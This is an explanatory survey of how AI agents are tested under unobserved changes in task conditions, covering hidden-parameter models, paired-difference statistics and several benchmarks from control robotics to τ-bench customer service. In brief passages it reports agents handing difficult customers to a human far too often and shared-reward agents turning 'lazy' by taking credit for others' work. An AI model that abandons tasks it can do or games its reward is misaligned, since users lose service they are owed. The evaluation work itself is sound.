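# Testing agents under shifts in hidden task parameters

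## Hidden parameters, regimes and matched scenarios

Some tests of artificial agents put the same agent through scenarios that look alike to it but differ in something it cannot observe. The hidden factor may be how patient a simulated customer is, or which of the available tools still works in a software task. The testers compare the agent's results across the scenarios and treat the difference as a measure of its robustness or its ability to adapt. The theory behind these tests comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, though many of the agents now being tested are language models.

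A driverless vehicle on a road of unknown grip has nearly all the parts of a test under shifts in hidden task parameters. The *agent*, a system that acts over several steps towards a goal, is the program that drives. An *episode* is one complete trip, from start to final outcome. The vehicle's sensors measure position, speed and heading but not the road's friction, so friction is a *hidden parameter*, a quantity that affects how the task unfolds or is rewarded and that the agent can at best infer, for instance from how far the vehicle slides when it brakes. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (Murillo-González and Liu, 2025) starts from almost the same case. Its ground robot cannot recognise terrain, so the same command from what looks like the same state leads to a different position and heading depending on the ground under its wheels.

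All trips on dry asphalt form one *regime* and all trips on ice another. A regime can also cover a range of parameter values, such as wet roads whose friction varies from trip to trip according to one distribution. A *shift* is a change of regime, either between episodes or unannounced in the middle of one.

To measure the effect of ice alone, a tester needs two trips that differ only in friction, with the same route, load, traffic and gusts of wind. These are *matched scenarios*. A simulator can supply them because a single starting number, the *seed*, determines its random events, so the same seed produces the same gusts at the same moments. The *paired difference* is the score on ice minus the score on the matched dry trip, averaged over many pairs.

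Ice slows every driver down, so the paired difference reflects both the road and the agent's driving. Testers therefore often run a *non-adaptive baseline* over the same trips, such as a rule that holds one speed and always brakes thirty metres before a bend. Some also compute a *reference policy*, which has full knowledge of the simulator, including friction, and shows how much the agent could have achieved. *Adaptation* is a change in behaviour, in response to evidence about the hidden parameter, that improves the outcome. For example, a vehicle adapts if it slides at one bend, brakes earlier at the next because of the slide, and gets a better result by doing so. If the vehicle has to merge in front of another driver whose patience is unknown, that driver, who is usually simulated, is a *counterpart*, and their patience is the hidden parameter.

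### The formal model

The standard model of step-by-step action is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that sets how much less later rewards count. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, added a parameter that the agent does not see:

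$$T(s' \mid s, a, \theta), \qquad \theta \sim P_\Theta .$$

The vehicle's next position depends on its current position and speed ($s$), its action ($a$), and the grip of the road ($\theta$). At the start of each task, $\theta$ is drawn from the distribution $P_\Theta$, and it stays fixed until the next task. The agent knows when a new task has begun but doesn't know the value of $\theta$. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris have in mind someone who picks up a bat of unfamiliar weight, which stays the same throughout the swing, or a cup with an unknown amount of liquid in it.

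This makes the problem easier than decision-making with hidden state in general, where the hidden part may itself move from step to step. For any given $\theta$, what remains is an ordinary MDP. An agent can hold a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each possible value, and revise it after each step by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \theta).$$

An agent's actions partly determine what it can learn about $\theta$, because a step provides evidence only if its outcome depends on $\theta$. Rolling straight ahead at constant speed gives a vehicle almost no information about ice, while braking lightly may be enough to show whether the road is icy.

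In the 2013 model, the reward function is the same for every task. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Such and Karaletsos, 2020) lets it depend on hidden parameters as well. In one example, a robotic arm has an unknown payload, which affects how it moves, and an unknown goal position, which affects which movements earn reward. Usage has since loosened, and *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) uses the 2013 model's name for a model in which $\theta$ affects both the dynamics and the rewards. The distinction still matters for testing, because if $\theta$ affects only the rewards, the environment responds to each action in the same way whatever the value of $\theta$, and an agent that sees no rewards until the end has no evidence from which to infer it.

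Other work drops the assumption that $\theta$ is fixed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020), each episode has its own $\theta$, and successive values are related, so past episodes help predict the next value. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives the hidden parameter, which describes a partner's strategy, its own transition function, so it can change within an episode. Murillo-González and Liu also allow changes within an episode, and their robot uses its recent movements to detect changes in terrain. A tool that stops working halfway through a job is formally the same case. Old evidence remains valid while $\theta$ is fixed, but if $\theta$ can change without notice, an agent that relies too heavily on old evidence will keep acting on an outdated value.

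### Three things that go by the name of robustness

Some papers define robustness as scoring well under the shifted conditions. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) measures it as the success rate over all tasks and perturbations, with a stricter variant that counts only the worst result on each task. Other papers define it as losing little performance relative to baseline conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides accuracy under perturbation by baseline accuracy and caps the ratio at 1, so an agent that improves gets no extra credit.

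These two measures can rank agents in opposite order. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on matched clean and perturbed versions of the same tasks. Its perturbations change things the agent can read, such as instructions and tool descriptions, so they are not hidden parameters, but the arithmetic is the same. On a set of banking, consulting and law tasks, Kimi-K3 fell from 40 to 39, a relative loss of 2.5%, the smallest of the ten. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88 to 47, a loss of 46.6%, the largest, but it would still be the better choice for work under the perturbed conditions. Xu and colleagues divide the loss by the clean score so that weak models do not look robust merely because they have less to lose, but the two measures still conflict here. They can also agree, as with GPT-5.6-Sol, which went from 85.5 to 80.6 and did well by both.

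Neither number measures whether the agent adapted its behaviour to the new conditions, which is what many readers take robustness to a hidden shift to mean. A vehicle that never exceeds walking pace arrives at about the same time on ice as on asphalt, so its performance barely drops even though it has not adapted.

Hidden parameters change the best policy in some tasks but not in others, and Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested one task of each kind. In cartpole, the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. They varied the pole's mass and length, but the best policy was still to push the cart in the direction the pole was falling. A steady score across poles is therefore not evidence that the agent adapted. In acrobot, the agent swings a double pendulum up to vertical, and a policy learned with one pair of masses generally does poorly with another. Their agent, which estimated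 the hidden parameters as it went, performed nearly as well as a planner with the true model by its second episode and was near-optimal by its fifth. An agent that started from one average model of all the pendulums took fifteen episodes.

An agent can adapt to a hidden parameter only if it has evidence about it. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) divides parameters into those an agent can identify from its interaction history and those it cannot. When a parameter can be identified, a robust policy without memory can perform worse than necessary because it stays cautious about something an agent with memory could find out. When it cannot, caution may be the best that any agent can do. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) draws a similar distinction between methods that train one common policy across a range of environments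 and methods that learn a mechanism for adapting to each. A benchmark that reports only final scores may well fail to distinguish agents trained in these two ways.

### A shift from what?

In some experiments, the tester knows the agent's training conditions. The agents in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) train only on standard cartpole and encounter altered versions only at evaluation. A drop in score on the altered versions is therefore direct evidence of how well the agents generalise beyond their training conditions.

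Nobody outside the developer can say this much about a large language model, and perhaps the developer can't always either. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that it is hard to define data that are truly new to a model with massive pre-training. To get a clear case, the study uses a small model trained from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, and then inserts some. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the evaluations it reported.

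Most language-model benchmarks can therefore test only a shift away from a reference scenario that their designers chose. This is a valid experiment, but it answers a narrower question. The designers don't know which regime the model has seen more of, only that the two differ in $\theta$. A model may have read a lot about angry customers and little about calm ones, which would make the "shifted" regime the familiar one.

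### The paired difference and its standard error

Let $w$ stand for everything about a scenario other than the parameter under test: the route, the load, the traffic, the seed. The quantity that a matched comparison estimates is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\,\text{score}(\text{agent}, w, \theta_1) - \text{score}(\text{agent}, w, \theta_0)\,\big],$$

the average effect on this agent's score of changing the hidden parameter from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ and nothing else. It is an average over the particular mix of scenarios in the test. With more mountain roads in the mix, the effect of ice would be larger, and a $\Delta$ of zero is compatible with gains on half the routes and equal losses on the other half.

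A tester could estimate $\Delta$ without matching, from one batch of icy trips and a separate batch of dry ones. Matching pays because of a textbook identity. If $X$ is the score under $\theta_1$ and $Y$ the score under $\theta_0$, with standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ and correlation $\rho$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(X - Y) = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y ,$$

and the standard error over $n$ pairs is the square root of this divided by $n$. A long route is long in any weather. If it drags down both scores, they rise and fall together across pairs, and the shared part cancels in the subtraction.

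Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in both regimes, and the tester has 600 pairs. A negotiation benchmark, *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gets that number from six types of simulated negotiator with 100 episodes each. The standard error of the difference is about 0.014 at $\rho = 0$ and about 0.009 at $\rho = 0.6$. A measured difference of 0.02 is therefore within the 95% margin at $\rho = 0$ (0.028) but outside it at $\rho = 0.6$ (0.018). Without the correlation, the tester would need 1,500 pairs to match the precision that 600 pairs give at $\rho = 0.6$.

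In practice, $\rho$ varies a good deal. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income over 22 shared seeds and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison, the estimated effect on wealth inequality was −0.039. The 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and from −0.097 to 0.018 when the analysis ignored the pairing, so only the paired interval excluded zero. Sharma's seeds governed whole training runs, though, so correlations this high may not carry over to finished agents. Pairing gains nothing when $\rho = 0$ and makes the estimate less precise when $\rho$ is negative. $\rho$ could be negative if steep descents shortened the dry trips but caused accidents on the icy ones.

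Sharing a seed also does not guarantee that two runs will have the same chance events. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in epidemic models in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. Most such simulators take all their random numbers from one stream. Once one run uses a number that the other does not, every later number may be used for a different purpose. In the vehicle's case, a skid that needs one extra draw could change the wind and traffic for the rest of the trip, removing most of the correlation between the two runs. Their remedy is to use a separate stream for each kind of random decision and reset it at each time step. For some applications, this cut the number of simulations needed for a given standard error more than tenfold. The two trips may still unfold differently, as they should if the ice matters,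 because only the chance events have to match.

Fixing the simulator's seed does not remove the randomness in the agent's own behaviour. A language model can answer the same prompt differently on each run, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons of models this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. A worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much this limits matching. Scores are 0 or 1, and the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so the questions contribute a variance of 1/12 and the model's sampling contributes 1/6. Both papers compare two models on the same questions, but the algebra is the same for one agent in two regimes. Matching can cancel only the variance from the questions, so with one run per scenario the correlation $\rho$ between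 scores in the two regimes cannot exceed 1/3, even if the shift has no effect. Averaging six runs of each scenario raises the limit to 3/4. Miller advises against reducing this noise by lowering the model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because that changes the behaviour under study.

These formulas all assume that the pairs are independent. Pairs that share a map or a counterpart are not independent, so the standard error must account for the grouping. Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error on one reading test in which many questions were about the same passage.

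## Agents tested outside the conditions they learned

When testers train an agent themselves, they can measure a shift from its training conditions. Researchers have built such tests by changing the physical constants of a simulated machine or the other players in a game. They have also tested language models under altered laws of physics. These models' training data is largely unknown, so the designers needed another way to make the test conditions new.

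### Physical constants inside and outside the training range

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) makes some of the physical constants adjustable in six simulated control tasks. Cartpole and acrobot were also used by Doshi-Velez and Konidaris. In the other four, the agent holds a pendulum upright, drives a car to a hilltop, or makes a robot move forward on two legs (HalfCheetah) or one (Hopper). Each task has two or three adjustable constants, such as the mass of the pole or the friction in the robot's joints, and the agent does not observe them.

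Every task has three regimes. In the default regime (D), the constants keep their standard values. In the random regime (R), the simulator draws each constant at the start of an episode from an interval around its standard value. In the extreme regime (E), it draws each constant from two intervals, one just below R's and one just above. HalfCheetah's joint friction, for example, is 0.8 in D, between 0.5 and 1.1 in R, and either between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 1.1 and 1.4 in E. All the constants in E are unusual at once, so a robot with extreme friction and a standard torso appears in none of the three regimes. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E. Some drop in performance is therefore expected, and the interesting result is how much the drop varies between agents.

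They trained agents in each regime and tested each agent in all three, which gives a grid of nine success rates. Let $S_{XY}$ be the percentage of successful episodes for an agent trained in regime $X$ and tested in regime $Y$. Three summary scores use five of the nine cells:

$$\text{Default} = S_{DD}, \qquad \text{Interpolation} = S_{RR}, \qquad \text{Extrapolation} = \left(S_{DR}\, S_{DE}\, S_{RE}\right)^{1/3}.$$

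*Interpolation* means doing well with new parameter values from the range the agent trained on, and *extrapolation* means doing well with values outside its training conditions. The extrapolation score is a geometric mean of success rates, so a single complete failure makes the whole score 0. An agent with success rates of 90%, 90% and 0% therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average is 60%.

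Success means reaching a fixed goal, such as walking 20 metres. Packer and colleagues preferred this measure to average reward because a heavier torso changes the robot's energy use, and therefore its reward, even if the robot walks just as far.

They compared two standard learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods meant to produce agents that generalise. EPOpt trains a single policy to work under all conditions. After an initial phase, it learns only from the tenth of training episodes with the lowest rewards. RL² trains an agent to adapt by giving it a memory of its recent states, actions and rewards. It keeps the constants the same for two episodes in a row so that the agent can use what it learned in the first episode during the second. EPOpt and RL² were each combined with both standard algorithms, which were also tested alone, making six variants. This table gives their average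 success rates over the six tasks, in percent. The RL² agents used networks with memory, and the others used networks without it.

| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

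When trained on varied constants, the standard algorithms did nearly as well with them as with fixed ones, but their scores fell more outside the training range. Packer and colleagues concluded that the standard algorithms generalise better than the specialised ones. The results in the table are mixed, since EPOpt with PPO, a specialised algorithm, has the best default and interpolation scores. It also leads plain PPO by 10.9 points in extrapolation, but 9.1 of those points come from the pendulum task, which plain PPO never learned even with the standard constants. Most of the lead therefore reflects plain PPO's failure to learn that task rather than a difference in how well the two methods extrapolate.

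The same caution applies to RL². Its low scores are weak evidence against adaptation, because in most tasks it had not found a working policy even in the default regime. The pendulum is an exception, since RL² with A2C succeeded in every default episode, but it had no clear advantage in extrapolation. It reached 81.8% there, compared with 79.6% for plain A2C using a network with memory and 90.3% for plain A2C using one without.

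The A2C agents in the table had no memory, so their 76.6% in interpolation must come from a policy that suits many settings rather than from adaptation. Packer and colleagues saw an example of such a policy in videos of HalfCheetah, where agents trained on varied constants leaned forward and, in the more extreme settings, took shorter, stiffer steps. This made them slower but seemed to protect them from falls.

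Unfamiliar settings are not always harder. In the car task, PPO's success rate was 84.1% in interpolation and 90.2% in extrapolation. Packer and colleagues plotted the agents' rewards against the car's mass and the force of the push, and found that much of the extreme regime combined a strong push with a light car, which reaches the hilltop in a few steps. Training and testing an agent in E would help show how hard those settings are in themselves, but none of the three summary scores includes that result.

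The testers kept the goal, the controls and the agent's network fixed while changing the constants. They compared averages over 1,000 test episodes per regime rather than matched scenarios. Each agent's prior experience is fully known because it consists of 15,000 episodes from a regime the testers defined. They also chose training settings, such as the learning rate, based only on success in the training regime, so this choice leaked no information about the shifted regimes into training.

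### What later control benchmarks added

In the 2018 grid, A2C and PPO tie in the default regime but are 15 points apart in extrapolation. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) uses its own benchmark to show more generally that choosing an algorithm by its training performance, then common practice, leads to the wrong choice if the goal is generalisation.

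*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of shifts. The benchmark has more than sixty tasks, mostly with simulated robots, and can disrupt them in three ways. It can distort what the agent observes with noise, carry out a different action from the one the agent chose, or change the environment itself, for instance its gravity, its wind or the length of the robot's torso. The environment changes are closest to the shifts in Packer and colleagues' grid. The disruption can be present in both training and testing, or only in testing.

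In one experiment, Gu and colleagues added random noise to the observations or actions of HalfCheetah agents trained with PPO. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell faster for agents trained without noise. This agrees with the 2018 finding that agents perform better under variation that was present in their training.

In the experiments with changing gravity, wind and body shape, the disruption was also present during training. For a four-legged robot, gravity varied between about 9.8 and 19.6 m/s² while the agent was learning. OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, did much worse under these conditions than under constant ones. Because the agent had experienced the full range of gravity by the end of training, this drop measures how hard it is to learn while the physics keeps changing, not how well a trained agent extrapolates.

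Disturbing or varying the training conditions sometimes improves an agent's performance, even under the standard conditions. One of the algorithms that Gu and colleagues tested for safety-critical tasks scored higher with disturbances than without them. In 2018, Packer and colleagues similarly found that some agents trained on random constants did better with the standard constants than agents trained only on the standard ones.

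### Familiar games with unfamiliar players

In a game with several players, the other players are part of each agent's environment, so a tester can create a new regime by replacing them, without changing the map or the rules. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built more than 80 test scenarios this way from 21 simulated game worlds. They call the agents under test the *focal population* and the unfamiliar co-players the *background population*. The hidden parameter is the background players' strategy, which a focal agent can infer only by watching what they do.

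Training takes place in self-play. If a game has eight players, eight agents learn by playing with one another for a billion steps. The testers then stop all learning and put some of these agents into a scenario with background players they have never met. Let $N$ be the number of players and $m$ the number of focal ones, let $c_i$ be 1 if player $i$ is focal and 0 otherwise, and let $R_i$ be that player's total reward. The score is

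$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, \mathbb{E}[R_i],$$

the average reward of the focal players alone. When focal players are in the majority, the scenario is in *resident* mode and usually tests whether their way of playing survives a few strangers. When they are in the minority, it is in *visitor* mode, which often tests whether a newcomer can recognise the local conventions and follow them.

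Leibo and colleagues added a third mode with no background players, in which every player is a copy of the same agent. It exposes agents that depend on one another's specialities. In a game where players run chemical reactions together, agents trained with the OPRE algorithm averaged 237.9 points in self-play but only 1.5 in this mode.

To put the scores on a scale, the testers also ran an agent that acts at random and an *exploiter*, an agent trained directly on the test scenario. The exploiter serves as a reference policy, although it learns by trial and error and can fall short of the best possible score. In most scenarios of a team game called King of the Hill, it did no better than random play because the background players were too strong for it to learn anything.

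The stag hunt illustrates the method. Eight players collect items that commit them to one of two strategies and then meet in pairs. "Stag" earns a high reward if the partner also plays stag, while "hare" is the safer choice. In two of the scenarios, one focal agent joins seven background players, who mostly play stag in one scenario and mostly hare in the other. The focal agent does best by playing the strategy that most of them play. This table gives the average rewards for ordinary OPRE agents, for OPRE agents trained to maximise the group's reward instead of their own, and for the two comparison agents.

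| Scenario | OPRE | OPRE, group reward | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 29.5 | 41.6 | – | 1.2 |
| Among stag players | 34.1 | 16.4 | 65.9 | 2.7 |
| Among hare players | 26.4 | 2.4 | 54.4 | 1.3 |

The agents trained on group reward scored best with each other and close to random play with the hare players. Leibo and colleagues attribute this kind of result to overfitting, in which the agents learned only to cooperate and so could be exploited by uncooperative strangers. This can't fully explain the result, because the agents also lost more than half of their self-play score with stag players, who were cooperating. Another likely cause is that training rewarded each agent for what the others earned, while the test counts only the visitor's own reward. Leibo and colleagues note elsewhere that shared rewards can produce "lazy" agents, which get credit for the work of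 others.

The ordinary OPRE agents scored about eight points less among hare players than among stag players. The exploiters also scored less there, so less reward is available among hare players. On a scale from random play to the exploiter, the ordinary agents reached about 50% in one regime and 47% in the other, so they did about equally well relative to the reward available.

An agent can score about the same in every regime because it does poorly in all of them, as results from a version of rock, paper, scissors show. In three of its scenarios, the opponent plays only rock, only paper or only scissors, so the best response is different in each. Exploiters earned 0.39, 0.38 and 0.37. Agents trained with A3C, a close relative of A2C, earned −0.01, 0.00 and −0.02. Judged only by the drop in score between regimes, the A3C agents would count as highly robust, even though they failed to exploit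 an opponent that made the same choice every time. OPRE agents did only slightly better, earning 0.07, 0.03 and 0.05.

In Melting Pot, the map, the rules and the trained agents stay fixed. The testers know everything about the agents' training, but not how new the background players' behaviour is to the agents. A background player the agents have never met may still use a strategy they saw in self-play, since they may have passed through phases in which some of them played hare or defected. Leibo and colleagues expect an agent to do well only if self-play has explored behaviour similar to that of the background players.

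### The same idea with language models

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applies the Melting Pot design to agents that act in ordinary language. In a mixed-motive scenario, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a program called the game master describes the situation to each player and determines the results of their actions. The evaluation was a public contest in late 2024, with 25 teams in the final round.

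The contest had five kinds of situation: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to join a strike, forming an alliance between two villages, and playing social dilemmas on a reality show. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 unseen scenarios, with new times and places, different numbers of players and new co-players. Most of these co-players were open to cooperation, but the organisers included some who were not, to see whether the agents would adjust.

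Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, such as the memory and the instructions for each step. Differences between agents therefore come from that code and from chance. Because all the results depend on one small model from 2024, the absolute scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. A label for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues also ran a baseline called the rational agent. Fifteen of the 25 submissions ranked above it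 on Elo, a rating based on pairwise wins and losses, but only five were clearly better in a statistical model that allowed for differences between scenarios.

Several participants reported that their agents scored markedly higher on the public scenarios than in the final test. Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams may have fitted their agents too closely to the public scenarios. It is hard to tell how much this contributed to the drop, because the setting, the number of players and the co-players all changed together, and the final scenarios may also have been harder for everyone. Melting Pot's stag hunt scenarios avoid this problem by changing only the background players.

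In the final stage of the contest, only the opponents changed, as the five leading submissions and the baseline played one another. The agent that had ranked first, with an Elo rating of 1588, came last of the six with 1433, below the baseline's 1459. The agent that had ranked fourth came first. Three other ways of combining the results put the former leader fourth, above the baseline, so the extent of its fall depends on the method. Elo is also sensitive to noise when agents are close together, and only 26 points had separated first place from fifth before the final stage. The rise of the agent that had ranked fourth is better established, since it won the final stage by every method.

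The organisers know which scenarios the teams could use to develop their code, but they don't know exactly what text the underlying model was trained on before the contest. There was a vast amount of it, no doubt including a good deal about haggling and strikes. The held-out scenarios are new to the teams and their code, but they may not be new to the model.

### Altered laws of physics

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) creates new conditions for a language model without knowledge of its training data. The standard laws of physics appear many times in any large model's training data, and the model can write them down without doing an experiment. *NewtonBench* therefore alters the laws, so that a remembered formula gives the wrong answer and the model has to discover the right one by experiment.

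The alterations change the form of a known equation but, as *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes in its account of the benchmark, they keep it dimensionally consistent, which means that the units on both sides still agree. Take Newton's law of gravitation as an illustration:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2} \quad\longrightarrow\quad F = G'\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^3}.$$

The force now falls with the cube of the distance instead of the square, and the new constant $G'$ has different units from $G$ so that the right-hand side still has units of force. The altered law looks reasonable, and only measurement can show which of the two holds.

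In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), the agent knows which variables matter and has a limited number of queries. For each query, it chooses values for the variables, and the simulator returns the value of the hidden law at that point. In the gravitation example, the agent could keep both masses the same and double the distance. Under the textbook law the force drops to a quarter, and under the altered law to an eighth. Two queries are enough to show that the remembered formula is wrong, although finding the whole equation also requires testing how the force depends on each mass. An agent that varies only the masses will see exactly what the textbook predicts and will not detect the change.

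The benchmark has 324 tasks, 27 in each of 12 areas of physics. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a method for automated discovery, breaks the 27 down into three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of system complexity. At the simplest level of system complexity, the system consists only of the hidden law. At the other two, the law is part of a larger system whose remaining equations the agent knows. In the gravitation example, the agent might see only an object's landing speed and have to work out the force using the known equations of motion.

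The main measure is symbolic accuracy, the share of tasks in which the submitted formula is mathematically equivalent to the hidden law, apart from the values of the constants. In the two 2026 studies that describe the scoring, a language model judges the equivalence. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery* also measures how well the formula predicts, using 5,000 test inputs and the error

$$\text{RMSLE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log(\hat{y}_i+1)-\log(y_i+1)\big]^2},$$

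where $\hat{y}_i$ is the formula's prediction and $y_i$ the true value. The two measures can disagree. A long polynomial that closely fits the hidden law over the tested range has a small prediction error but counts as a failure on symbolic accuracy.

According to a summary of *NewtonBench* on the website Papernotes, GPT-5, the best model in the original evaluation, reached 75.9% symbolic accuracy overall and 40.3% on complex systems. Complex systems add known equations around the hidden law but don't change how far the law departs from textbook physics. The lower score therefore shows how much harder it is to isolate a law from indirect measurements, which would probably be difficult with an unaltered law too. The benchmark also varies the difficulty of the law's own equation. Lower accuracy on harder equations could mean that a remembered formula interfered, or only that more complicated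 formulas are harder for anyone to find.

Zheng and colleagues also found that performance was extremely sensitive to measurement noise. Giving the stronger models a code interpreter, a tool for running their own programs, could make them do worse, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for a formula that was good enough. A model can misjudge when it has enough evidence even if it has fully accepted that the textbook law no longer holds.

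Testing a model under ordinary physics as well would help separate reliance on memory from general difficulty. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) starts with a room where three balls obey ordinary physics, then changes a single law of that room in each of the next fourteen scenes. A model that does well in the first scene and badly in the others may be relying on what it has read. But the first scene is the only control for all fourteen changes, some of which are surely harder to notice than others. *PhysGym* instead varies how much prior knowledge the agent receives about each task, which shows how much a model depends on that knowledge. It takes a changed law to test whether the model can overrule what it already knows.

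NewtonBench changes a physical law while keeping the area of physics and the method of measurement fixed. It doesn't require a record of the model's training because it assumes that the model has learned the standard law, which is close to certain, and that it was not trained on the altered one. The second assumption was safest when the benchmark came out. The code is now public, so a newer model may have been trained on the altered laws. A developer may also have trained a model on similar exercises with other laws, so that only the formula would be new to it.

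## Customer-service agents with difficult simulated users

Two customers asking a shop for the same refund can behave very differently. One gives the order number at once, while the other writes in fragments and gets angry at the first delay. The agent doesn't know in advance which kind of customer it has, so the customer's disposition is a hidden parameter. In these tests, a language model plays the customer from a written description and may not behave as described.

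### How τ-bench works

Several studies of this kind use τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues released in 2024. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer whose instructions contain a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and details such as a name and postcode. The agent under test never sees these instructions, so it has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them. It has tools for reading and changing the company's database, and a policy it must follow.

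After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state for that task. It also checks that the agent's replies contain any information the task requires (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). The score is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise, so an agent that refunds the right item to the wrong card scores 0.

This check doesn't depend on the customer's tone, so the same target applies to a polite customer and a furious one. A tester can therefore add a temperament to the customer's instructions while keeping the goal, database, policy and tools fixed. Some random draws still differ between the two conversations, so testers run each task several times.

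### Four kinds of difficult customer

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built four difficult customers on top of the τ-bench one:

- The *impatient* customer may get angry when the agent reports a failure, or when it has all the information it needs but hasn't finished. An outburst becomes more likely with each such event, and after the first one the customer stays hostile.
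- The *tangential* customer chats about unrelated interests and complains if the agent ignores the chat.
- The *incomplete* customer writes fragments such as "Book train, 2" or sends messages that break off in the middle.
- The *unavailable-service* customer asks for things the tools can't do, such as reserving a window seat through a booking tool with no seat option.

Shim and colleagues add three requests to the unavailable-service customer's original goal, so this customer differs in more than disposition. The correct final database stays the same because the agent can only decline these requests.

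A difficult customer can also make a task impossible, for example by leaving before giving a travel date. The agent's failure would then not be evidence about its robustness. To prevent this, Shim and colleagues split each goal into pieces of information and have a language model track which ones the customer has given. If the customer tries to leave too early, the tracker makes sure the customer gives the remaining pieces. If a message is cut off, the tracker counts the missing part as unsent. A second check keeps the customer from leaving while the agent still has to act or is waiting for a confirmation. Afterwards, another model checks that the customer gave all the necessary information, and the testers rerun any conversation that fails this check.

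They also left out eight τ-bench tasks that should end with a transfer to a human. Agents transferred difficult customers far too often, and giving up would have counted as success in those tasks.

The table shows each model's success rate with cooperative customers and the percentage of that rate it kept with each difficult customer. MultiWOZ is a set of 89 booking tasks for trains, taxis, restaurants and accommodation, and the τ-bench rows cover the other 157. Each task ran four times.

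| Model and tasks | Cooperative success | Unavailable service | Tangential | Impatient | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MultiWOZ | 92.7 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 95.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, MultiWOZ | 23.6 | 71.6 | 41.5 | 113.1 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-235b-a22b, MultiWOZ | 77.8 | 80.2 | 73.7 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-30b-a3b, MultiWOZ | 48.3 | 97.7 | 56.3 | 84.9 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70b, MultiWOZ | 62.6 | 87.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 | 77.6 |
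| GPT-4.1-mini, τ-bench | 45.5 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 98.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, τ-bench | 12.0 | 83.3 | 56.7 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-235b-a22b, τ-bench | 41.4 | 88.9 | 78.0 | 90.8 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3-30b-a3b, τ-bench | 27.9 | 95.3 | 73.1 | 88.9 | 107.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70b, τ-bench | 21.8 | 84.9 | 67.4 | 81.7 | 75.2 |

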